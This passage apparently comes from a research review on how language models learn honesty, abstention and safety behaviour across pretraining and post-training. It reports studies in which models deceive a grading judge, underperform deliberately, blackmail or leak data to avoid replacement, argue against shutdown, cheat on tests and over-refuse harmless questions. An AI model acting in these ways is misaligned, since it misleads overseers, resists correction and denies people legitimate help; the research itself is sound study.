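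Weak hedging does not show that a surface cue controls how a model hedges. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether such cues were related to the gap between the confidence models stated and the confidence their behaviour implied. The gap was unrelated to a question's length or to whether it contained a year, digits or several names. Other cues, such as topic or tone, could still matter.

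Models also have separate internal features that affect how much they hedge. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identified 20 features linked to expressing uncertainty in Qwen3-4B and turned them up while the model judged events. Turning them up further made the model sound less and less certain about improbable events, but for probable events it caused a small shift that did not grow. The features' effect therefore seems to depend partly on what the model represents about the event, because features that only inserted hedging words should have affected both kinds of event similarly.

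### Learning to say "I don't know"

What a model learns about abstaining depends on which answers its training rewards. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), a common method is to find the questions a model already answers correctly and train it to decline the rest. This ties abstention to what the model knows, but the model may still decline too often or invent answers.

Other methods instead tie abstention to whether the question has an answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions about dates, including some with no answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina in 1966, after her divorce. "No Answer" earned a reward of 1 if the question had no answer and 0 if it had one, while a correct answer earned up to 2. A model does best to guess if it can tell that an answer exists but doesn't know it. The model therefore learns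 to recognise unanswerable questions, which is a different skill from recognising its own ignorance.

The form of a question can also prompt abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, 2025) gave three models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third option. "Unknown" was never the correct answer, but the models chose it 35% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. Ling and colleagues conclude that models may learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention, and report that the effect emerges through instruction tuning.

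The models may have been more uncertain than this suggests. With the extra option removed, they got about 66% of the problems they had abstained on right, compared with 79% of all the problems. Guessing would give 50%. If a model can solve a share $k$ of the problems and guesses on the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, so $k$ is about a third. On this simple assumption, the models were guessing on the other two-thirds, where abstaining was reasonable. One model also wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests it had worked out a purpose for the odd option. The cue made abstention more likely, but the models still abstained more on problems that were harder for them.

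Training for other purposes can make models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem cannot be solved but often do not state this in their answers.

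In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, after which it answered many questions it should have declined. Probes fitted before this training could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions afterwards. When the researchers then trained the model on examples of admitting ignorance, its honesty score recovered sharply within 60 steps. They conclude that the model had kept its awareness of what it knew and lost only the ability to express it.

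The quick recovery is weaker evidence than the probes. On questions with false premises, the repair raised the model's F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions from 57% to 69%. But the model declined more questions of both kinds, and the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions fell slightly, from 23 to 21 percentage points. Another repair method reached 67% with a gap of only 2 points, so a model can score well by declining almost everything. On a different test, the gap did widen, from 17 to 32 points. Sixty steps of repair may therefore have restored the model's tendency to decline questions in general, but restored the link between declining and what it knows only in some cases.

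### Training models to confess

Models can also learn to report their own failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a model answers a request and then writes a report on whether it followed each instruction. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, and admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the answer.

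In one experiment, models had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and a weak model judged the results. The models learned to deceive the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failed answers as training went on. The same judge also scored the models' confessions, but the confessions' accuracy on failed answers rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues suggest that an honest admission is easier to produce and verify than a convincing lie.

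They also tested the method on kinds of misbehaviour that differed from the training tasks. When a model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where trained models often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the motive. The transfer suggests that the models learned more than a few stock admissions. They may still have learned to check their work more thoroughly rather than become more willing to tell the truth, and tests in which untrained models give false confessions would help to distinguish these explanations. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, similarly found that training models to report misbehaviour they had been told to commit also made them report misbehaviour that nobody had requested.

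Hopkins and colleagues had less success with a simpler task. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie categories in the study to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those categories but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Training on false denials of one ability helped with false denials of another, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The models seem to have learned what particular lies look like. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no such training, so a model can recognise its lies before anyone trains it to report them.

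The two projects differ in model, training method and the level of detail in the report, so it is unclear which difference matters. Some failures may also be unrelated to cues. A model that chose an answer because a star was printed beside it may be unable to detect that cause when it explains its choice, in which case no label can teach it to report the cause.

### Does honesty follow the same order as refusal?

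Honesty fits the same pattern only in part. As with harm, a model can represent truth before post-training, and the representation can survive when the model's behaviour departs from it. Honest-sounding language also resembles the form of a refusal, since models can learn hedges and "I don't know" without using them where their answers are most likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues' restyled base models recovered most of the gain in truthfulness, which is consistent with this.

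The connection between concept and behaviour seems to develop differently for honesty than for refusal. Base models vary in how often they refuse, and post-training does much to link refusal to harm. But truth already affects what a model writes during pretraining, as seen in the Pythia checkpoints. Post-training can extend this partial connection, as honesty training did for the censored models, or weaken it, as the reward for user satisfaction did. Honest behaviour may therefore appear before some kinds of dishonest behaviour.

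None of these studies of honesty can establish the order of learning within post-training. Du and colleagues and Ying and colleagues compared finished models, and Liang and colleagues compared a model before and after one kind of training. Shi and colleagues tracked behaviour step by step but did not probe the model at each step. Hopkins and colleagues found that most of the improvement in lie detection came within 50 steps, but they also took no internal measurements. To find out when what a model represents as true becomes connected to what it says, researchers would need to run a truth probe, record statements under pressure and measure the accuracy of hedged answers, all at the same checkpoints.

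## Experiments that change when alignment is taught

Measurements at checkpoints can show that a concept appeared in a model before a behaviour did, but not whether the order mattered. To test this more directly, researchers train several models on the same kinds of data, vary only when the safety-related data begins, and compare the finished models. If the concept-first account is right, starting early should matter little, because ordinary pretraining already supplies the concepts. It should matter more if early training limits what later training can connect.

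### Safety data from the start, later or never

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, and continued it to the end. Until that point, they trained the models only on text that classifiers had rated as safe. They trained a comparison model only on such text throughout.

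The safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and had three main parts:

- **Explanatory rewrites.** A language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the facts and explain the harm. A page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- **Refusals.** The most harmful pages became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason. Some of these dialogues then became articles about ethics.
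- **Harm labels.** A special token appeared at random places in harmful text, at about 5% of positions.

Sam and colleagues tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. The mathematics contained nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. They generated responses with ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, and with SafeBeam. SafeBeam extends ten candidate responses in parallel and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce the harm label next.

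| Stage | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model that had read only safe text gave the most harmful responses. The models that received safety data early complied slightly more often with ordinary requests, so they did not become safer by refusing everything. Average scores on general ability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%.

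The results changed when an algorithm searched for strings of tokens that would make the model comply with a harmful request. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the one that started at 0%. With ordinary decoding, the start time made no clear difference.

### A clearer concept without safer answers

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on each model's final-layer activations to separate safe web pages from harmful ones. The probes worked best on the model that had received safety data from the start, but that model was not the safest under ordinary decoding. If a clearer concept of harm were enough for better behaviour, it should have been the safest as well.

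SafeBeam suggests why it did not. Apart from a normalisation step, a model's score for producing the harm label next is a weighted sum of its final activations, like the score of a linear probe. Teaching a model to predict the label therefore comes close to building a harm probe into its last layer. Without the labels, an early start improved separation only slightly. The clearer representation improved behaviour under SafeBeam, which checks this score at every step and drops responses that score badly. Ordinary decoding has no such rule, so a model can represent its response as harmful and keep writing it.

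The probe classified web pages, while most of the safety tests used requests. A model could become better at distinguishing a history of a massacre from a recipe without becoming better at recognising a request for help with violence. The error ranges for harmful responses come from repeated sampling, so they do not show how much the best start time would vary if the researchers repeated pretraining.

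In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the training text to teach the missing connection between recognising unsafe content and stopping it. They divided documents into short segments and added a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. The text ended after an unsafe verdict, so a model trained on it learned to judge its own writing and stop when it was unsafe. One 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, and another only in post-training. The first model identified 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the second, but raised slightly more false alarms. It was also harder to attack, partly because it made fewer mistakes about what was unsafe. As with SafeBeam, better recognition came with safer behaviour because the verdict could end the response.

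### More data or earlier data?

An earlier start also meant more safety data. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model that started at 0% of training received safety data over 600 billion tokens, compared with only 240 billion for the model that started at 60%. The researchers argue that timing must matter too, since more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. But an intermediate amount might be best regardless of when it is introduced. Diluting the safety data for the models that started earlier, so that every model saw the same total, would distinguish between these explanations.

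A comparison by Maini and colleagues has the same problem. After mathematics fine-tuning, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when harm labels had appeared in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they had appeared only in instruction tuning. Pretraining contained far more labelled text, so the difference may come from quantity rather than timing. Li and colleagues' early-start model likewise saw many more verdicts.

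Outside safety, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They taught 135-million-parameter models about music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Every model saw the music texts exactly once, but the share placed in pretraining rather than post-training varied from none to all. Immediately after post-training, the models that had seen all the music texts in that stage predicted music text best. After the chemistry training, the best models were those that had seen some of the music texts in pretraining. Timing therefore affected how well the models retained what they had learned.

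In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept training on music until each model stopped improving. The models then performed almost identically, but those with earlier exposure forgot less during the chemistry training. A safety test right after post-training could miss the same kind of difference. Maini and colleagues' models all gave almost no harmful responses after instruction tuning, but the conventionally pretrained model's rate of harmful responses almost quadrupled after fine-tuning on mathematics.

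Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, which learns strong components of its data first. Suppose a feature is useful only for music and has strength $\beta$ in music text. Ordinary pretraining gives it a strength of zero. If music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's strength becomes $\alpha\beta$, and the network learns it if $\alpha\beta$ is high enough. Without early exposure, the feature stays at zero even in post-training, so the network has to adapt features that music shares with other subjects. Chemistry training then overwrites these shared features.

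The explanation may apply less well to harm. Ordinary web text already contains a lot about harm, so the relevant features would not start at zero. Real networks can also form new features during fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise recommends adding specialised data as early as possible, but it is about performance in a particular domain.

### Why safe text alone did worse

Maini and colleagues had already found that removing harmful text could backfire. They pretrained models on successively richer data, gave them all the same instruction tuning, and fine-tuned them on mathematics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

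| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and explanatory rewrites | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Their explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it. If so, the model could link its refusals to little besides the wording of the training examples, which would make form-first learning more likely. But the first two rows differ by only five percentage points, and the experiment did not test what the refusals depended on. Maini and colleagues also say the ethics articles brought the largest gain, but the rate fell by 5.1 points when they added the articles and by 8.5 when they added refusals.

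Li and colleagues showed another reason why filtering can fail. They invented a set of drugs and outcomes and trained small models on statements about them. Some statements gave a drug's effect, including harmful side effects, while others named a drug that would produce a given effect. Only the second type counted as unsafe, and only when the effect was harmful. The researchers removed every unsafe statement from pretraining and then trained the models to refuse requests for a drug that would cause harm. The models refused direct requests, but they gave the harmful answer 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the start of the response, and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

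Filtering did not remove the model's ability to give harmful answers, because it could work out the removed statements from what remained. It had learned which drugs caused harm from their side effects, and how to go from an effect to a drug from harmless examples. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes prevented this, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%. Adding safety verdicts instead kept accuracy at 75% and cut the two rates of harmful answers to 8% and 2%.

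### Text about how AI systems behave

Removing text can help when the test concerns something else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether stories and articles about AI influence how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a tempting but misaligned option and either took or declined it.

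The models then chose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, and the researchers held back the second set.

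| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering probably helped here because the scenarios test what an AI would do, rather than whether it recognises a harmful request, and ordinary text contains many stories in which AI systems turn on people. But after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, which is close to Maini and colleagues' explanation.

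All the models received the same SFT and preference optimisation. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the added documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points.

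In a separate comparison after post-training, a model that read about aligned AI only in the last 1% of base training did almost as well as one that read about it throughout, with misaligned choice rates of 15.2% and 13.2%. The late model had seen about a tenth as much of this text, so quantity cannot explain its success. The concept-first account can explain it if the model already understood the situations and only needed to learn which choice an AI assistant makes. The model may instead have learned a simpler association between AI characters and agreeable-sounding options. The held-back questions make it unlikely that the model memorised answers, but they used the same two-choice format, so they do not rule out this association.

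### Different timing for refusals and moral choices

Late training was less successful in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the idea that post-training selects a character the model learned in pretraining. The researchers tried to supply that character by adding short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token dataset. Measured by length, half of these documents were harmful and half harmless. In each comment, the assistant character judged the passage against a written constitution.

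One 3-billion-parameter model read the comments throughout pretraining, while another learned the same comments only in the final stage. Both then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations with the character. The early model did better on moral choices:

- In dilemmas involving AI, it chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the late model. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must report or hide them.
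- On the hardest questions about applying the constitution, it scored 14 points higher.

The late model did as well or better on attacks designed to overcome refusals. Starting late was therefore enough to strengthen refusals but not to change the model's choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Minder and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues as showing that earlier safety training produces more robust models, but the earliest start was not the safest with ordinary decoding.

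Most of the early model's advantage appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, it chose the risky action only 2.8 points less often than a model that had never read the comments. After SFT, the gap was 18.2 points. This larger gap depended on the SFT responses matching the character. When SFT used the same prompts with ordinary responses, the early model gained little extra on the dilemmas. As in Park and colleagues' image model, training had produced something that ordinary tests did not reveal until a later stage connected it to the prompt.

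To test what had carried over from pretraining, Minder and colleagues also removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did. Citing an article is partly a matter of form, so this shows that pretraining influenced the assistant's responses, but it doesn't show that the model understood the values.

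The moral choices also survived changes that damaged refusals. When the researchers deleted each model's refusal direction, all the models became easy to attack, but the early model kept its lead on the dilemmas and the constitution. After further training on chemistry, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection. Mixing in 5% safety examples returned the rate to about 2%. Maini and colleagues' early training did help preserve refusals, perhaps because their pretraining data contained refusals and the comments mostly did not.

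The early and late models differed in more than the timing of the comments. The late model's final stage had almost three times as many steps as the stage it replaced, and the learning rate was falling to zero, so each comment may have changed the weights less. The early model also did not improve in every respect, since the ordinary model was the least likely to choose actions in which an AI resists human correction.

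Tice and colleagues changed models' moral choices by adding documents late in training, but the comments that Minder and colleagues added late did not have this effect. The documents described AI systems facing choices much like those in the test, while the comments never addressed the test dilemmas. Late training may therefore be enough when the test resembles the training data, but values may need to be taught earlier to apply more broadly. The models also differed in size and post-training, so a direct comparison would have to test both kinds of text at both times on the same model.

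### Small models and short training

These models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on less than half as much text as even the small OLMo-2 model. It is hard to predict how the results would change at larger scales. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of early comments over no comments in the AI dilemmas grew from about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 18 in the larger one. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so either its size or the extra text could explain the difference. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion parameters. Among those given verdicts only in post-training, larger models were much better at recognising unsafe text than smaller ones, although the early-start models still did better.

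Post-training was also brief. It consisted of SFT, to which Tice and colleagues added preference optimisation. None of the studies tested whether early alignment survives the long reinforcement learning that developers now use. Whether it lasts can also depend on who controls later training. Li and colleagues' model withstood fine-tuning on harmful examples when the developer mixed in about 30 examples from the model's original SFT data and prompted it to begin with a verdict. Without those measures, its rate of harmful responses rose from 7% to 79.5%.

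Minder and colleagues tested moral choice with fixed options and read the models' preferences from the probabilities of those options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they could write freely. A model that prefers to report fabricated data in a two-choice question may not do so in a long task with software tools, which these models could not perform. Pretraining also takes too much computing time to repeat easily. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so they could not repeat them with different random seeds.

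## Experiments that teach reasons as well as examples

A training example shows a model what to do but rarely why. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer might represent blackmail as wrong, or it might have learned only that assistants in similar scenes usually send a polite email. Developers can add the reasons to the example responses or to documents that the model reads beforehand. If good behaviour then carries over to situations that look nothing like the examples, it may depend on a concept. Several experiments from 2026 found such transfer. But researchers also found it for habits with no moral content, such as putting answers in a box, so transfer alone is weak evidence of a concept.

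### The same choice with better reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in their tests reduced misconduct much further when the responses also included ethical reasoning. To get the reasoning, they added an instruction when generating the responses and removed it before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and leaves final decisions to people. Without an instruction, an assistant that could sabotage a rival ship-repair system mostly compared the two systems' safety, then briefly ruled sabotage out. With the instruction, an assistant that could alter performance data called this falsification, objected to how managers would use the data and looked for a proper channel to raise its objection. Both assistants resisted, so the training sets differed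 in how the assistant reasoned rather than in what it chose.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried data that was less like the tests. In their "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the approval process. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests ways to speed up human decisions.

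| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting similar temptations, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also had the best overall score on an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on the 30-million-token and 85-million-token sets of temptations.

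Two released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial temptations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. But it illustrates how training on cases similar to a test can help a model pass that test while improving its behaviour elsewhere much less.

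### Better reasons or better writing?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their results may instead come from how they produced the advice. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution is Anthropic's document setting out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Skipping a separate step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%.

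The rewriting could have changed the advice, tone or thoroughness of the responses as well as the reasons. The result therefore shows that the quality of the response matters a great deal, but not which aspect of it matters. The comparison between responses to temptations with and without ethical reasoning is better evidence because the choice stayed the same, although the responses with reasoning may also have been more careful in general. A stricter test would compare equally well-written responses that give different reasons for the same recommendation.

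De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a small version of this test. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice about food, pets, pest control and other subjects involving animals. One set of responses explained why the animals' suffering mattered. In another set, they kept the recommendations but replaced that explanation with practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, the model trained on the explanations about suffering expressed more concern for animals. It did not bring animals into programming questions, where they were irrelevant.

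The reasons therefore mattered even when the recommendations were the same. However, the score measured how much concern a response expressed, which is partly a matter of form. Replacing the reasons removed much of the language of concern from the training responses, so a model that merely imitated them would have produced the same difference. A better test would be to have the model choose between options that affect animals, without explaining its choice.

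De la Fuente and Conmy also used reasons to teach a bad trait. They trained models to argue against being shut down, then tested them in 36 scenarios with up to eight turns of conversation. The trait was strongest in the model whose training responses gave the most explicit reasons from its own point of view, so reasons can evidently strengthen bad behaviour as well as good. In one scenario, the model acted as a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available, citing what it had learned about troubleshooting.

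Their simplest experiment shows how a reason could work through its wording alone. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then counted how often it also boxed its answers to other prompts, such as requests for gift ideas.

| What came with the boxed mathematics answers | Other answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| A neutral sentence about the question being one of many | 62.5% |
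| A sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training signal on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

Once the model has written that it always boxes its answers, boxing the next one is the natural continuation. Adding that sentence to the start of a response also made boxing more likely, much as a stock apology leads into a refusal. The neutral sentence's effect is harder to explain because the sentence does not mention boxes, and other filler sentences also raised the boxing rate, to between 21.5% and 62.5%. The model may have learned to open every answer with the neutral sentence, which then acted as a cue for the box.

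The same mechanism may be at work in Claude. The reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' training data was part of the visible response. After training on advice, the model listed its options in a blackmail scenario and assessed each one before acting. Once it has written that blackmail would be a betrayal, it is less likely to write a threat next. This would be useful, but the good behaviour might then depend on the model having room to write its reasoning. An experiment that made the model act immediately would show how much the behaviour depends on this.

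### Reasoning and refusals

If reasoning helps a model judge requests by their harm rather than by alarming words, it should reduce both harmful answers and over-refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training three base models in three ways. One version of each model learned from example responses alone, through SFT. A second learned from responses in which reasoning about safety came before the decision. A third learned through ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. The table shows the rate of harmful responses to two sets of harmful requests and the refusal rate on 250 harmless questions from XSTest.

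| Model and training | Harmful responses: StrongREJECT | Harmful responses: WildJailbreak | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with reasoning | 7% | 45% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference optimisation | 1% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 31% | 44% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | 8% | 39% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference optimisation | 0% | 3% | 32% |
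| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 7% | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT with reasoning | 4% | 37% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference optimisation | 4% | 19% | 32% |

In all three models, adding reasoning lowered both the StrongREJECT rate and over-refusal, as would be expected if refusals had come to depend more on harm. It helped little or not at all on WildJailbreak, where requests disguise their intent more thoroughly. Adding reasoning therefore seems to have improved the models' judgement of requests with visible intent more than their ability to recognise hidden intent.

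The Gemma figure of 1% may be too low, because Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a model that reasons before it declines may not use them. Preference optimisation did better on both harmful sets in Llama and Gemma, but it requires pairs of responses, so it used a different mix of training data. The advantage could come from the data or the method.

Internal measurements also showed that, in every model, the refusal directions from SFT and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the later middle layers after SFT or preference optimisation, but rose gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a distinct kind of refusal computation.

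That computation does not necessarily rely more on a concept of harm. A model that reasons first has less need to settle on a refusal before it starts writing, so the signal may differ because the model decides later. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusals to answers.

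### Documents about a character

Models can also be taught reasons through documents as well as example responses. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated articles about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, then gave each model the same ordinary chat training. A large mixture that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not involve blackmail, and many described situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user.

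Stories can include a character's reasons for acting, which a list of rules or a short chat response seldom does. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories mattered. They wrote many of the stories to show healthy ways of handling criticism and conflict, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well. Reblitz-Richardson's small comparison of training texts doesn't settle this either, because neutral text did about as well as fables.

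A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. They conclude that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve recall and behaviour separately. Comparing models trained on the same amount of text would control for this.

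Another result suggests that internalisation was incomplete. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think themselves. The gap remained after training on high-quality responses in line with the constitution, and was present in Claude Opus 4.5. In the terms Hubinger and colleagues used for goals, the models could represent the constitution's values as facts about Claude without fully adopting them. The word "you" may also bring up different training text from the word "Claude", such as older chatbots' statements about having no opinions.

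The benefits of the documents lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a smaller Claude model reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, and the three already trained on constitutional documents remained better aligned than the fourth throughout. But this is a fairly easy test, because reinforcement learning on harmlessness rewards much the same behaviour as the documents describe. Long training on programming or other tasks with no moral content would be a harder test of the learned values.

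### Identical examples, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that training a model on documents can change what it learns from later examples. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. Their method first trains the model on generated documents that discuss and explain the spec, then on example conversations.

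One experiment demonstrated this with preferences about cheese. Two copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model learned the same set of preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things or only a taste in cheese. Before this training, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to support for America. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

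The examples were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese examples also showed the values, but less strongly. The cheese examples therefore strengthened the values, even though they didn't mention art, transport or politics.

This result supports the data-dependent account, because what the model had read determined which value the examples strengthened. It also fits the concept-first account of where the values came from. A base model already has the concept "affordable", since it can tell a bus from a limousine, so the documents only had to connect that concept to the assistant's preferences.

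Li and colleagues applied the method to scenarios in which an AI working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each example conversation was a single chat exchange.

| Training after the original model | Misconduct: Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct: Qwen3-32B |
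|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents mattered less as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct without the documents. Li and colleagues note that this may mean the method adds little to intensive training on reasoning, or that the test had become too easy to show a difference.

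The experiments also compared ways of writing the spec. When it contained only five bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule as permission for a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Expanding the rules into many detailed ones lowered the rate to 12%, and explaining the values behind them lowered it to 2%. Each change on its own also reduced misconduct overall.

Documents may also make the learned behaviour more durable. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models on harmless, unrelated tasks. At its lowest point, the model trained only on examples had lost 88% of its reduction in misconduct, while the model also trained on the documents had lost 39%. They ran the experiment once per model, so the exact gap is uncertain.

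Other developers' tests suggest that the benefit varies. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that documents about aligned AI improved choices in multiple-choice dilemmas and documents about misaligned AI worsened them. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues reported, and all the models started from much higher scores. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on example conversations. The conversations gave the model traits that held in unfamiliar situations.

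### Broad transfer without explanations

Good behaviour can also spread when training rewards it without explaining it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with conversations written to call for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. In one, a warehouse manager wants the firmware on 620 robots updated within 50 minutes so their lights look brighter for a visiting VIP. The criteria for a good response include choosing the least risky plan and stating the remaining risk.

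These conversations replaced 5% of the model's usual reinforcement learning data. The new model scored better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model trained on the usual data with the same amount of computing, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

For a second model, that 5% contained only health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the comparison model. Narrow training on good conduct had broad good effects, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

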